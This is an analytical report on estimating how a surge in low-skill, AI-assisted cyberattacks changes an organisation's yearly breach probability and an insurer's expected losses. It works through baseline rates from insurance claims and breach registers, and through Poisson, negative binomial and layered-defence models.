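# Estimating how a rise in low-skill cyberattacks changes an organisation's chance of a breach

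## What is being estimated, and why more attacks do not mean proportionally more breaches

Cyber risk estimation is the attempt to estimate how often an organisation will suffer a damaging intrusion or online fraud, and how much it will lose. Companies use these estimates to decide what to spend on security, and insurers use them to set premiums. Making them was hard even before AI was a factor. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* that loss data are scarce and that the threats keep changing.

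AI tools can write a convincing fraudulent email or work through the steps of a break-in, so people with little technical skill can launch attacks that used to take training or a team. If such attacks become ten times as common, we need to estimate how much more likely a particular company is to have a breach next year, and how much more an insurer with thousands of similar customers should expect to pay. There is little reason to expect either to increase tenfold.

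The question became pressing in the autumn of 2026. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that many of the firms that investigate break-ins saw a sharp rise in cases in October, and that some turned victims away. Cyber insurance had been getting cheaper at the time. Its prices are too low if the rise lasts and the new incidents cost as much as the old ones, but neither is certain.

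The quantity to estimate depends on who needs it. A company's risk manager wants the chance that the company will have a breach next year, to weigh against the price of better defences or an insurance policy. An insurer wants the average over all its policyholders, because its premiums have to cover that average plus some margin. A reinsurer, which insures the insurers, pays mostly in years when a great many policyholders claim, so it needs to know how large losses can get in a bad year.

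### From an attacker to a loss

In this report, an attack attempt is one try by an attacker against one organisation, whether or not anyone notices it. If a criminal sends the same phishing email (a message that impersonates someone trustworthy to get a password or a payment) to 5,000 companies, that counts as 5,000 attempts, nearly all of which fail. A breach is an attempt that gains access or obtains a fraudulent payment and costs the organisation money. The success rate per attempt is the chance that an attempt becomes a breach.

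Datasets often define a breach differently. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 43% of businesses reported a "breach or attack" in the previous twelve months. About half of those businesses reported only phishing. Only 19% of businesses reporting a breach or attack, or about 8% of all businesses, reported any negative outcome, and the median cost of the most disruptive event was £0. The 43% is therefore mostly a count of businesses that noticed an attempt, which makes it unsuitable as a breach probability in a model.

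The 43% figure is also a poor measure of attack volume. Interviewees told DSIT's researchers that phishing seemed to be increasing, yet the share of businesses affected stayed level. Both can be true because the figure counts a business only once, even if it gets ten times as many phishing emails.

The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a widely used annual report on breaches, errs in the other direction. According to ASIS International, it counts a breach only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. That can leave out plain theft of money. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, describes a claim handled by the cyber insurer Coalition. An employee joined a video call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive, heard about a confidential acquisition, and sent US$190,000 to a Hong Kong bank account. The fraud could have worked without the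 criminals seeing any confidential files, so an analyst who took the breach rate from a count of data disclosures could miss it, even though it is a breach under the definition used here.

Only some breaches lead to insurance claims. A policy normally has a retention, the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. The insurer pays nothing for a breach that costs less than the retention, so a rise in small breaches can do real damage to companies while barely changing claim frequency, the number of claims per policy per year. The cost of one breach or claim is its severity. The expected loss is the breach rate multiplied by the average severity, added up over the types of attack. Insurers watch the loss ratio, their claims costs as a percentage of premiums, to see whether prices are keeping up with claims.

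### A low-skill attacker and a low-skill attack

Unskilled attackers existed before AI. Security people have long called them "script kiddies", meaning attackers who reuse malware written by more capable groups (Urosevic, *From script kiddies to deepfakes*). A trade grew up to supply them. Most cybercrime now relies on ready-made services, templates and scripts that circulate underground (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*).

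A low-skill attack relies on ready-made tools, or on AI doing the expert work, and targets common weaknesses instead of one chosen victim. The definition doesn't depend on the attacker's ability, so a highly competent gang is making low-skill attacks when it sends the same phishing email to half a million addresses, and a beginner is making a skilled attack when their AI system studies one company and finds a way around its particular defences.

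The distinction between an attack's level and the attacker's used to matter less, because people's own skill capped what they could try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-risk non-profit SaferAI and co-authors, uses an existing scale that grades attacks from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The paper then applies those grades to attackers, so an OC3 attacker is one who can manage OC3 operations at most. This simplification is sensible for the world before AI, where the paper's estimates start, but AI could undermine it.

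How far has that gone? The best-documented case comes from Amazon's security staff, in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Between 11 January and 18 February 2026 one person or a small group, with low-to-medium technical ability and a great deal of help from commercial AI services, got into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. The way in was weak passwords on devices whose owners had left them reachable from the internet. AWS judged that the same reach would earlier have taken a larger and more skilled team. But against well-defended networks the attacker mostly failed, and moved on to easier ones. These were low-skill attacks by a low-skill attacker, in professional quantities. (The 600 is a count of devices. Some organisations owned several, and it does not tell how many lost money.)

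Hughes and colleagues found a smaller effect from AI. They searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and concluded that AI coding tools gave low-skill actors little benefit over the scripts they could already download. AI helped mainly with bulk work such as running bots and writing the opening emails of a fraud. Forum posts are an indirect measure, since people who work alone with a chatbot have less reason to post. Still, in both accounts, AI adds volume to old methods. Both also date from early 2026. By the autumn, experts whom Reuters interviewed for Claims Journal's article were attributing hackers' greater effectiveness to freely available tools that let AI models carry out long operations almost unaided. Modellers who assume that unskilled people can carry out only low-skill attacks should recheck that assumption often.

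The victims change as well as the attackers. Small and medium-sized companies can now be caught up in automated campaigns even if they aren't valuable targets individually, according to *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026). Being an unattractive target no longer protects such a company much.

### The basic identity

The breach rate, written λ, is the expected number of breaches per organisation per year. For any one type of attack it is a product:

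λ = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × success rate per attempt

The rates of different types of attack can be added together. Splitting risk into separate factors is ordinary risk-management practice. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the sequence completes and by the resulting harm. They estimate these factors separately because AI can affect each one differently. In the nine cyber scenarios that the SaferAI team and its co-authors modelled, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk, though they call their numbers illustrative and advise against using them for decisions.

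Their models add up the damage to all victims of a given kind. A single company needs a narrower version, in which "attackers" means those who target it during the year and "attempts" means the tries aimed at it.

The first two factors multiplied together give the number of attempts, and the volume multiplier is the number of attempts after AI divided by the number before. Modelling AI as a multiplier on existing kinds of attack fits the view of Meredith Schnur, who leads the US and Canada cyber practice at Marsh, a large insurance broker. She called AI "an amplification of risk in all areas" in Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). A multiplier of ten can come from ten times as many attackers, or from the same attackers each making ten times as many attempts. The success rate may well differ between the two cases, because new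 attackers are probably less skilled than experienced ones.

The risk manager's number is the breach probability, the chance of at least one breach in a year. To get it from λ, cut the year into n short slices, each with a chance λ/n of a breach. The chance of getting through every slice unharmed is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ) as the slices get shorter. So

breach probability = 1 − e^(−λ)

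This holds when breaches arrive independently of one another, as a Poisson process, which is a standard starting point in insurance mathematics. Awiszus and colleagues let the rate vary over time, and only its total over the year enters the formula. For example, if attempts surge to ten times the normal level for one month and then fall back, the year's total is only 1.75 times the normal one.

### An example firm

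A hypothetical company has a breach rate of 0.02 a year, with 0.015 from low-skill attacks and 0.005 from skilled ones. Its chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − e^(−0.02), or 1.98%. Among a thousand such companies, an insurer would expect about 20 breaches a year, 15 of them from low-skill attacks.

Nobody knows how many attempts the firm receives, but the estimate does not depend on that number. If 1,000 low-skill attempts reach the firm each year, the success rate per attempt must be 15 in a million. If an analyst counts every junk email and the total is 100,000, the success rate must be 15 in 100 million. Both give 0.015 successful attempts a year. The estimate does depend on how the number of attempts and the success rate change together when AI arrives, and on the analyst counting attempts the same way before and after.

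If low-skill attempts rise tenfold and nothing else changes, the low-skill rate goes from 0.015 to 0.15 and the skilled rate stays at 0.005. The total rate is then 0.155, 7.75 times the old one. The breach probability rises to 14.4%, about 7.3 times its old value. It rises by a smaller factor than the rate because some of the extra breaches hit a firm that has already had one that year, and the probability counts each firm only once.

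"Hold everything else still" is the weak part, for four reasons:

1. The added attempts may be worse than the old ones, as when an attacker with AI help reaches hundreds of networks but gives up at the first well-defended one.
2. Defences may hold, because a filter that blocks one copy of an email blocks ten thousand copies as easily, or they may give way at defence saturation, the point at which attempts outrun the people and systems that check them and the success rate per attempt starts to rise.
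3. The added breaches may be cheap: the security firm Rapid7 saw lower-level intrusions spike while its count of severe incidents stayed level, Claims Journal reported.
4. Breaches may cluster, because a flaw in software that thousands of firms share, or malware that spreads from one firm to the next, can hit many of them in the same week.

The first and third pull the loss below the proportional figure, and saturation can push it above. For a given average rate, clustering leaves the expected loss unchanged but concentrates breaches in a few very bad years instead of spreading them evenly. Modellers call a single cause that raises the breach rate of many organisations at once a common shock. They estimate losses in the rare bad years with a catastrophe model, which simulates many possible large events and the losses from each across a whole portfolio of policies. The formula 1 − e^(−λ) still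 gives the example firm's risk manager a reasonable answer as long as λ is right on average. But a reinsurer who applied it to a thousand such firms as if they were independent would badly underestimate losses in the worst years.

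## Setting the baseline breach rate from breach and claims data

The breach rate λ has to come from records of past breaches, and an error in it carries through every later step. If the example firm's true rate is 0.04 a year and its analyst uses 0.02, every estimate of its losses will be half the right figure, however carefully they estimate the effect of AI.

For a small or mid-sized company, the best starting point is an insurer's claim frequency. Coalition, the insurer that handled the deepfake fraud, received 1.54 claims per 100 policies in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). In its own announcement, Coalition (2026) gave a 3% rise on the year before and a base of more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, but not the rate itself. The magazine's other figures are consistent with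 that rate. For instance, ransomware accounted for 0.32 claims per 100 policies and 21% of all claims, which implies a total of about 1.52.

To turn 1.54% into a rate for one company, an analyst has to decide which events count, check how many organisations could have had one, allow for unreported breaches, and adjust for the company's size and industry.

### Which events count, and where to find them

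Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) counts a claim when a policyholder reports a cyber matter that led to a gross loss. This is close to a breach as defined here, because someone has to lose money. But the total also includes system failures, copyright complaints and privacy lawsuits. Email compromise, fraudulent transfers and ransomware together account for 1.21 claims per 100 policies, so an analyst who wants only deliberate attacks should start with a rate between 1.21 and 1.54.

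Coalition files each claim under a single type, so when a compromised mailbox leads to a fraudulent transfer, the claim is filed as transfer fraud. In 2025, 52% of transfer frauds began with a compromised mailbox. These add about 0.22 claims per 100 policies to the 0.47 filed as email compromise, so anyone modelling attacks on mailboxes should use about 0.69 and avoid counting those frauds again as transfer fraud.

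Academic researchers have mostly worked from public lists of breaches, which include uninsured organisations. The best known comes from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), a Californian nonprofit. Its free archive holds more than 9,000 US data breaches from 2005 to 2019 (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025, *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*). It leaves out frauds that expose no personal data, and many of its entries were not attacks. In an earlier copy, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016, *Hype and heavy tails*) found that negligence, such as losing a laptop, caused nearly twice as many breaches as malice.

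The VERIS Community Database contains more than 10,000 security incidents that volunteers record in a standard format. Only about 3,000 of them have a confidence rating of medium or high, according to Guo and colleagues. Verizon, whose staff maintain the format, pools cases in a similar way for its yearly breach report, which defines a breach narrowly. These collections are good for learning how breaches happen, such as what share began with a stolen password, but they don't give a yearly breach rate for a typical company.

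Advisen, now part of Zywave, sells a database of cyber events, some with loss figures. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) started with 132,126 of these events at 49,495 organisations between 2008 and 2020. After they dropped events missing a loss figure or basic facts about the company, 3,792 remained, under 3%. Advisen gathers its records from news media, regulators, state notification sites and outside vendors, so the remaining events probably lean towards losses large enough to attract a lawsuit or news coverage.

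Breach lists can count the same incident differently. In 2017 attackers broke into a booking system that the travel company Sabre ran for other businesses. PRC recorded one event, but the public registers of US state attorneys general recorded many, because each affected business had to notify separately. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* that insurers should count each affected client separately, since each can make its own claim.

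### Finding the denominator

None of the public lists includes a count of the organisations that could have appeared on it. The copy of PRC that Edwards and colleagues used had 4,571 breaches over nearly eleven years, or about 430 a year. Dividing by the roughly six million US firms with employees gives a yearly chance of about 0.007%, some two hundred times lower than Coalition's claim frequency. This figure is too low to use as a baseline, because most breaches never reach the list.

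Dividing an insurer's claims by its number of policies gives a claim rate, but insurers don't always publish the number of policies. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* reports around 300 claims for the first half of 2025, in line with a year earlier. Outsiders can't convert that count into a rate without knowing how many policies Allianz had.

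The claims rate also depends on when the policies are counted. Suppose an insurer grows from 80,000 to 100,000 policies during a year and receives 1,540 claims. Its claims rate is 1.54% using the closing number of policies and 1.71% using the average number in force. The average gives the better measure because many of the new policies were in force for only part of the year.

Coalition compared itself with the whole US market on 2023 data and found that it had 73% fewer claims than the industry average. Its own claims rate that year was about 1.6%, so the industry average must have been close to 6%. Should a typical company use 1.6% or 6% as its baseline?

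Coalition credits the gap to its choice of customers and the help it gives them, which may well explain some of it. But the average also depends heavily on customers' size. In 2024 firms with less than $25 million in revenue made 64% of Coalition's claims at a rate of 1.07 per 100 policies, so they must have held nearly nine-tenths of its policies. The rate was 3.99 for firms with revenue between $25 million and $100 million, and 5.97 for larger firms. An insurer with the same rates but equal numbers of small, medium and large customers would average about 3.7 claims per 100 policies, even though no company would be more or less at risk. The 6% figure is therefore mostly unhelpful to a small company, which should compare itself with other small companies.

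Insured companies also differ from uninsured ones of the same size. Coalition counted 614 businesses that learned of critical weaknesses when they asked for a quote, neither fixed them nor bought the policy, and had a ransomware attack in 2024. Its claims data leave out these businesses. A company that has never gone through an insurer's checks should probably assume a higher rate than the published one, though the figures don't show how much higher.

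### Late and missing reports

Avanzi and colleagues use the term reporting propensity for the number of breaches reported divided by the number that happened. An analyst can study a trend without knowing this ratio, as long as it stays constant, but to set a baseline they have to divide the reported count by it. The informal surveys that Edwards and colleagues cite put the share of security incidents that go unreported at anywhere from 60% to 89%. Correcting for underreporting would therefore mean multiplying the reported count by between 2.5 and about 9.

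The number of recorded breaches depends heavily on notification laws. When Australia made reporting compulsory, notifications rose by 712% from the number made under the previous year's voluntary scheme. Indiana requires organisations to notify its attorney general of every breach that affects a resident, while Washington requires this only for breaches that affect more than 500 residents. About 7% of the breaches in Indiana's register affected more than 500 residents, compared with 90% in Washington's. Pooling the two states' data would therefore mix mostly small breaches with mostly large ones.

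Claims data suffer less from underreporting, because a policyholder who reports a large loss gets paid. Policyholders have less reason to report losses below the retention, which the insurer wouldn't cover. An analyst would get the example firm's rate of 0.02 by taking Coalition's 1.54% and assuming that 77% of breaches turn into claims (0.0154 ÷ 0.77 = 0.02). The 77% is a guess, and the baseline is inversely proportional to it.

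Some breaches are reported late. Guo and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which companies took more than 200 days on average to detect a data breach. Insurers call the missing events "incurred but not reported" and estimate their number from past reporting delays. If three-quarters of the breaches in earlier years came to light within twelve months, and an analyst knows of 15 breaches from a period that ended twelve months ago, the best estimate of the total is 20. The method fails if delays change. Avanzi and colleagues found delays lengthening in the registers of eight US states, so estimates based on the old pattern would be too low for recent quarters.

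Coalition accounts for delay by measuring every period's claims at six months of age. This makes years comparable as long as delays hold steady, but it leaves out claims that take longer to surface, so 1.54% is a little low as a baseline.

### Adjusting for size and industry

Two insurers' figures for 2025 show how much an organisation's size matters. The second set comes from Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), and the two insurers define their size bands differently.

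| Policyholders, by yearly revenue | Claims per 100 policies, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk & Insurance on Coalition: all sizes, five countries | 1.54 |
| Coalition: under $25 million | 1.21 |
| Coalition: over $100 million | 5.72 |
| Chubb, US: under $100 million | 1.39 |
| Chubb, US: $100 million to $999 million | 5.22 |
| Chubb, US: $1 billion or more | 9.95 |
| Chubb, Europe and UK: up to $10 million | 1.58 |
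| Chubb, Europe and UK: $11 million to $499 million | 1.51 |
| Chubb, Europe and UK: $500 million or more | 1.75 |

Small firms make between 1.2 and 1.6 claims per 100 policies with both insurers, in America and in Europe. Large firms claim several times as often as small ones in America, but not in Europe. Chubb attributes this difference mainly to lawsuits, which are routine in American claims and rare in European ones. A large American company that uses 9.95% as its chance of a break-in is therefore counting many disputes that may not have involved one, such as lawsuits over website tracking software. The gap between small and large firms in Europe has also narrowed because, as Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) notes, claims from small businesses rose sharply while those from larger ones fell to a five-year low.

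Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) analyses claims from mid-size to large enterprises, so a ten-person firm should not use an average from it as its baseline.

Claim frequency varies less with industry than with size, and the industry figures change a lot from year to year. In 2024, consumer staples, which includes farming and food, had the highest claim frequency among Coalition's customers, at 2.60 per 100 policies, and real estate had the lowest, at 1.02. In 2025, materials companies had the highest, at 2.37.

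Applying separate factors for size and industry can count the same effect twice. For a small property company in 2024, it would mean multiplying that year's overall rate of 1.48% by 0.72 and by 0.69, which gives 0.74%. That is too low if property companies claim rarely mostly because they are small. The true rate probably lies between 0.74% and about 1.05%, which is roughly what either factor would give alone. Unless an insurer publishes rates by size and industry together, it is safer to use the size band and treat industry as a small correction.

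### Trends, and counts that are mostly zero

If the breach rate was already rising before AI arrived, last year's figure needs correcting before it is scaled up for AI. Edwards and colleagues tested for such a trend in the PRC data at a time when industry reports described a worsening problem. They tried letting the typical size and number of breaches follow a curve over time, but the curve didn't fit well enough to justify the extra complexity. They found that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had risen over ten years. The apparent trend came from a few enormous breaches, which can lift a yearly average because breach sizes vary so widely.

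Later studies support the finding for that decade but not its extension to later years. Avanzi and colleagues used registers from eight states, corrected for late reports, and found that breach frequency was roughly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards in every state. Malavasi and colleagues found that counts in the Advisen data rose until 2014 and then drifted down, but the database only covers incidents that become public, so this pattern could reflect a change in reporting rather than in risk.

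Unlike the registers, claims fell at first. Among Chubb's small American customers, they fell from 2.55 per 100 policies in 2020 to 1.19 in 2022, which Chubb credits to better security among its clients. The registers and the claims can both be right, because insurers can choose their customers, and a register that lists every client of a breached supplier will grow as companies share more suppliers. For an insured company, claims are the better guide, and they don't justify adding an upward trend from the registers.

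Whatever the source, the counts for individual firms are nearly all zeros. At a rate of 0.02, about 980 firms in a thousand have no breach in a given year, about 20 have one, and roughly one firm in five thousand has more than one. A firm's own history is therefore a poor guide to its risk, and even ten years without a breach is only weak evidence that it is safer than average. The example firm has an 82% chance of going that long without one, and a firm with five times its risk would still have a 37% chance.

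Large portfolios remove much of the chance variation in claim rates, but not all of it. Coalition's 100,000 policies, at a claim rate of 1.54%, would produce about 1,540 claims a year. Chance alone would move that number by up to 5% either way in most years, so a 3% rise from one year to the next may be due to chance.

The usual model for breach counts is the Poisson distribution, which gives the formula 1 − e^(−λ) for the chance of at least one breach. It assumes a fixed rate, so the variance of the counts equals their mean. The negative binomial distribution lets the rate vary between firms or periods. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where μ is the average rate, so the variance exceeds the mean. The parameter k measures how similar the rates are, and a smaller k means the risk is more concentrated in a few firms.

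Edwards and colleagues compared the Poisson and negative binomial distributions with the number of breaches made public each day. Most days had none and few had more than two. The negative binomial fitted closely (p = 0.99 in a test for mismatch, where a high value means none was detected), and the Poisson fitted badly (p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰). The researchers favour the explanation that breach rates vary between organisations and between attackers. They also mention that companies may announce breaches on Fridays or the day before a holiday to avoid attention, in which case some of the clustering would come from the timing of the announcements, not of the breaches.

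For one firm, the choice between the Poisson and the negative binomial makes little difference while the breach rate is low. Under the negative binomial, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 + μ/k)^(−k), where μ is the average number of breaches and a smaller k means a more uneven group. With the example firm's average of 0.02 and k = 0.5, a guess that describes a very uneven group, the chance is 1.94%, against 1.98% under the Poisson. After the tenfold rise in low-skill attempts, when the average is 0.155, the two give 12.6% and 14.4%. The gap widens because, for the same average, more of the breaches in an uneven group fall on repeat victims. For an insurer, the larger issue is whether many firms' rates rise together, which modellers handle with tools such as Hawkes processes (where one breach makes another more likely) and copulas (which link separate risks).

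### Predicting one organisation's own rate

An average breach rate for a size band gives careful and careless companies the same estimate. Researchers have tried to improve on this by predicting breaches from signs visible outside the company and from activity on its machines.

Guo and colleagues merged several incident databases with 527 facts about each company from a data vendor, such as its location, opening hours and customer reviews. They trained models to predict which of five types of incident a company had in a given year, and how many. They scored the first task with weighted F1, which combines the share of predicted incidents that were real with the share of real incidents that the model predicted, and gives common types more weight. A perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.64 on companies and years it had not trained on, and models that used only industry and revenue scored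 less than 0.63, so the 527 facts added little. Predicting the number of incidents was harder, and the best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.36 with the actual numbers.

A bigger obstacle to using this as a baseline is that the data seem to leave out companies in years when they had no incident. The researchers built their table from incident records, with one row for each company and year in which an incident occurred. A model trained on such data can learn what kind of incident a victim is likely to have, but not how likely a company is to become a victim. The model may also be learning differences in reporting. A company's state was among the strongest predictors, and the researchers suggest that stricter notification laws could be one reason.

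*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) uses 12 weeks of data from inside the networks of 23 organisations, covering 110,924 machines. The data came from Mnemonic, the Norwegian security company that employs Peters and Eian and monitors its customers' networks. Their system, LEFSA, records each machine's exposure, software weaknesses, protections, signs of threat and any incident during one week, then estimates the chance that the machine will appear in a security incident the next week. Incidents occurred in 0.134% of the 952,770 machine-weeks.

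The headline result is a ROC-AUC of 0.90. If someone picks a machine that went on to have an incident and another that did not, the model will have given the first a higher score nine times out of ten. This is a good ranking, but incidents are so rare that even a good ranking produces many false alarms. A second measure, PR-AUC, shows this better, because it is roughly the average share of flagged machines that really had an incident as the analyst loosens the threshold. It was 0.23. That is far above the 0.06% to 0.27% that random guessing would get, and still far from reliable. (Accuracy was 99.87%, but a model that always predicted "no incident" would have scored about the same.)

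A baseline needs to get the chance of a breach right, as well as rank organisations correctly by risk. The predicted chances differed from the observed ones by 0.094 percentage points on average. Peters and Eian call that well calibrated, and the difference is small in absolute terms, but it is about 70% of the average chance, which was 0.134%.

These incidents also aren't breaches in the sense that matters for losses. The 0.134% works out at about 1,280 machine-weeks with an incident, or about 55 per organisation in under three months, whereas the example firm expects one breach in fifty years. Most of the incidents can't have cost much, and Peters and Eian acknowledge that some may not have been real compromises. To get a breach rate from LEFSA, an analyst would need to know what share of incidents lead to a loss, and the study doesn't measure losses. Adding up the machine-level chances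 would also greatly understate the worst weeks, because the number of incidents varied about 37 times as much as it would if machines were independent.

Neither approach lets an analyst enter a higher attack volume. The company model has no measure of attempts. LEFSA's threat signals look closer to one, but they record what security tools noticed on particular machines, and the model learned from them which machines were in trouble during an ordinary twelve weeks. Multiplying the signals by ten would produce the forecast for a machine with unusually many signals in a normal period, not for a normal machine in a period with ten times the attacks. In one test period the model's accuracy and calibration both dropped noticeably, and Peters and Eian suspect a temporary change in attackers' behaviour, customers' networks or security procedures. A large rise in low-skill attacks would be a bigger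 change of that kind. For now, an analyst can use such models to judge whether a company's breach risk is above or below average, but has to account for the rise in attempts separately.

### How a baseline goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to use old data. Among American companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, Chubb received 26.16 claims per 100 policies in 2020 and 9.95 in 2025. A risk manager using the 2020 figure would set a baseline more than two and a half times too high. The free PRC archive is even more out of date. Avanzi and colleagues report that it has few breaches from after 2018, and cite researchers who trust it only up to 2017.

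Mixing definitions can distort the estimate just as much. In the UK government's survey, about 8% of businesses reported a negative outcome from a breach or attack, and the survey's median cost was £0. Coalition's UK policyholders made 1.09 claims per 100 policies in 2024, and the average claim cost $35,000. Either rate can be sound for its own purpose, but an analyst who takes the frequency from the survey and the cost from the claims will overstate the expected loss about sevenfold.

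The last trap is that claims from 2025 already include attacks that used AI. Chubb believes that criminals have been adopting large language models nearly as fast as ordinary consumers. Suppose AI had raised the example firm's low-skill breach rate by half before 2025, from 0.010 in 2022 to the 0.015 in its baseline. If an expert expects ten times as many attacks as in 2022, and the success rate per attempt stays the same, the forecast rate is 0.10. Multiplying the 2025 baseline by ten gives 0.15, which counts the rise before 2025 twice.

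It is better to keep the recent baseline and measure the rise in attacks from the same date. If the baseline comes from 2025 claims, the volume multiplier has to be attempts after the rise divided by attempts in 2025, and anyone asked to estimate it needs to know that. A baseline from before 2023 would also avoid the double counting, but it would be out of date, because defences, insurers' requirements and the mix of attacks have changed since.

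## Turning a number of attacks into a breach probability

A baseline from 2025 claims gives the example firm's breach rate at the volume of attacks it faced that year. To estimate the effect of a higher volume, an analyst needs a formula that relates the number of attempts to the chance of a breach. The simplest one assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same small chance of success.

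Let q be the success rate per attempt and n the number of attempts in a year. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

breach probability = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − q is very close to −q. That makes (1 − q)ⁿ very close to e^(−nq), and the formula becomes

breach probability ≈ 1 − e^(−nq)

This is the earlier 1 − e^(−λ), with λ equal to nq. The approximation is close to the exact formula even for attacks that succeed fairly often. In one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues assumed that 6.4% of attempts succeed. For ten such attempts on one firm, the exact formula gives a 48.4% chance of at least one success, and the approximation gives 47.3%. At the example firm's success rate of perhaps 15 in a million, the two formulas give practically the same answer.

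While the breach rate is low, the probability rises almost in proportion to it. Doubling the rate from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the probability from 1.98% to 3.92%. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the probability only from 39% to 63%, because more of the added breaches hit firms that would have had one anyway. Out of 1,000 firms with a rate of 1.0, about 368 have no breach in a year, 368 have exactly one, and 264 have two or more.

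Unlike the probability, the expected number of breaches rises in proportion to λ. Those 1,000 firms have 1,000 breaches between them, twice as many as at a rate of 0.5, so estimates of total losses should use λ rather than the probability. Murray and colleagues do this by multiplying 10 criminal groups by 200 attempts each, a 6.4% success rate and $0.8 million per success, to get $102 million a year. Doubling the attempts doubles the total, which is reasonable when the attempts are spread over many victims. With enough attempts, the same multiplication would give a single firm a breach probability above 100%.

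### Five times the attempts

If low-skill attempts against the example firm rise fivefold and the added attempts succeed as often as the old ones, the rate of successful low-skill attacks rises from 0.015 to 0.075. Adding the skilled rate of 0.005 gives a λ of 0.08, which raises the breach probability from 1.98% to 7.7%.

The added attempts may succeed less often, for instance if they come from beginners. Let m be the volume multiplier and r the success rate of the added attempts divided by that of the old ones. Then

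λ = 0.005 + 0.015 × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With m = 5 and r = 0.25, the low-skill rate only doubles, so λ is 0.035 and the breach probability is 3.4%, less than half the previous answer. But r can be above 1 if AI makes the new attempts better than the old ones. At r = 2, the probability would be 13%.

An analyst can't tell which of these is happening from a count of breaches alone, because five times the attempts with r = 0.25 produces the same number of breaches as twice the attempts with r = 1. The analyst also has to count attempts to distinguish them.

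### When attempts are copies of each other

The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often false. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) points out that worms and botnets produce huge numbers of attempts that aren't very independent, so defences that stop one copy typically stop the rest.

Suppose a filter misses 2% of new scam emails, and each employee who sees one has a 1% chance of falling for it. A single copy then succeeds 0.02% of the time. If 20 copies arrive, the chance of a breach is 0.02 × (1 − 0.99²⁰), or 0.36%, close to the 0.4% given by the formula for independent attempts. For 1,000 copies, that formula gives 18%. The true figure is 2%, because the filter has a 98% chance of stopping every copy, however many arrive.

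Copies add even less when an attack involves no human decision. A script that tries one known flaw against a patched server will fail however many times it runs. If the example firm's low-skill attempts were all of this kind, five times as many copies would leave its low-skill rate at 0.015, while five times as many distinct attacks would raise it to 0.075. The volume multiplier should therefore count distinct attacks wherever the data allow.

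AI makes this harder because it can vary every attempt cheaply. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, works out what happens if the attempts become fully independent but must get through several layers of defence. If there are d defences and each fails with probability p, the success rate per attempt is p^d, and

breach probability = 1 − (1 − p^d)ⁿ

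Five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of breaching a firm with ten defences that each fail 43% of the time. Every extra defence multiplies an attempt's chance of success by p, the probability that a defence fails, so the number of attempts a firm can withstand grows exponentially with the number of defences. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can offset enormous increases in attacks.

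The number of extra defences needed to offset a rise in attempts depends on how often each defence fails. By Lohn's formula, offsetting a tenfold rise takes 2.7 more defences if each fails 43% of the time, or one more if each fails 10% of the time. That could still be a lot for a company with one part-time IT person. The formula also holds only if the defences fail independently, and a stolen password that opens several systems gets an attacker past several defences at once.

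In Lohn's model of attackers who learn from their failures, a defence that an attacker has beaten stays beaten for that attacker, but every attempt risks detection, after which the firm repairs everything. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is below 5%. I would not rely on this example, though, because the result is extremely sensitive to the chance of detection.

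Halving the detection rate to 2.5% makes a breach almost certain by the same formula, and overworked security staff could cause a drop of that size. However, Lohn's calculation overstates the danger from many attackers because it leaves out that a repair prompted by one attacker also shuts out others who had found the same password or flaw.

Attempts also come in bursts, for example after someone publishes a new software flaw. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) model these bursts in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, using a Hawkes process applied to attacks instead of breaches. With their settings, a base rate of 27 attacks a year becomes an average of about 61. Bursts matter for deciding when to spend on security, but they barely change the yearly breach probability of a firm that blocks nearly every attack. At the example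 firm's breach rate, bursts of this strength would change it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

### When firms differ

An insurer must apply the formula to thousands of firms whose breach rates differ. Modellers often assume that the rates follow a gamma distribution, because averaging 1 − e^(−λ) over that distribution gives the negative binomial formula from the baseline step, with k as the shape parameter. When k is 0.5, a quarter of firms have less than a tenth of the average rate, and the riskiest tenth of firms account for about 44% of expected breaches.

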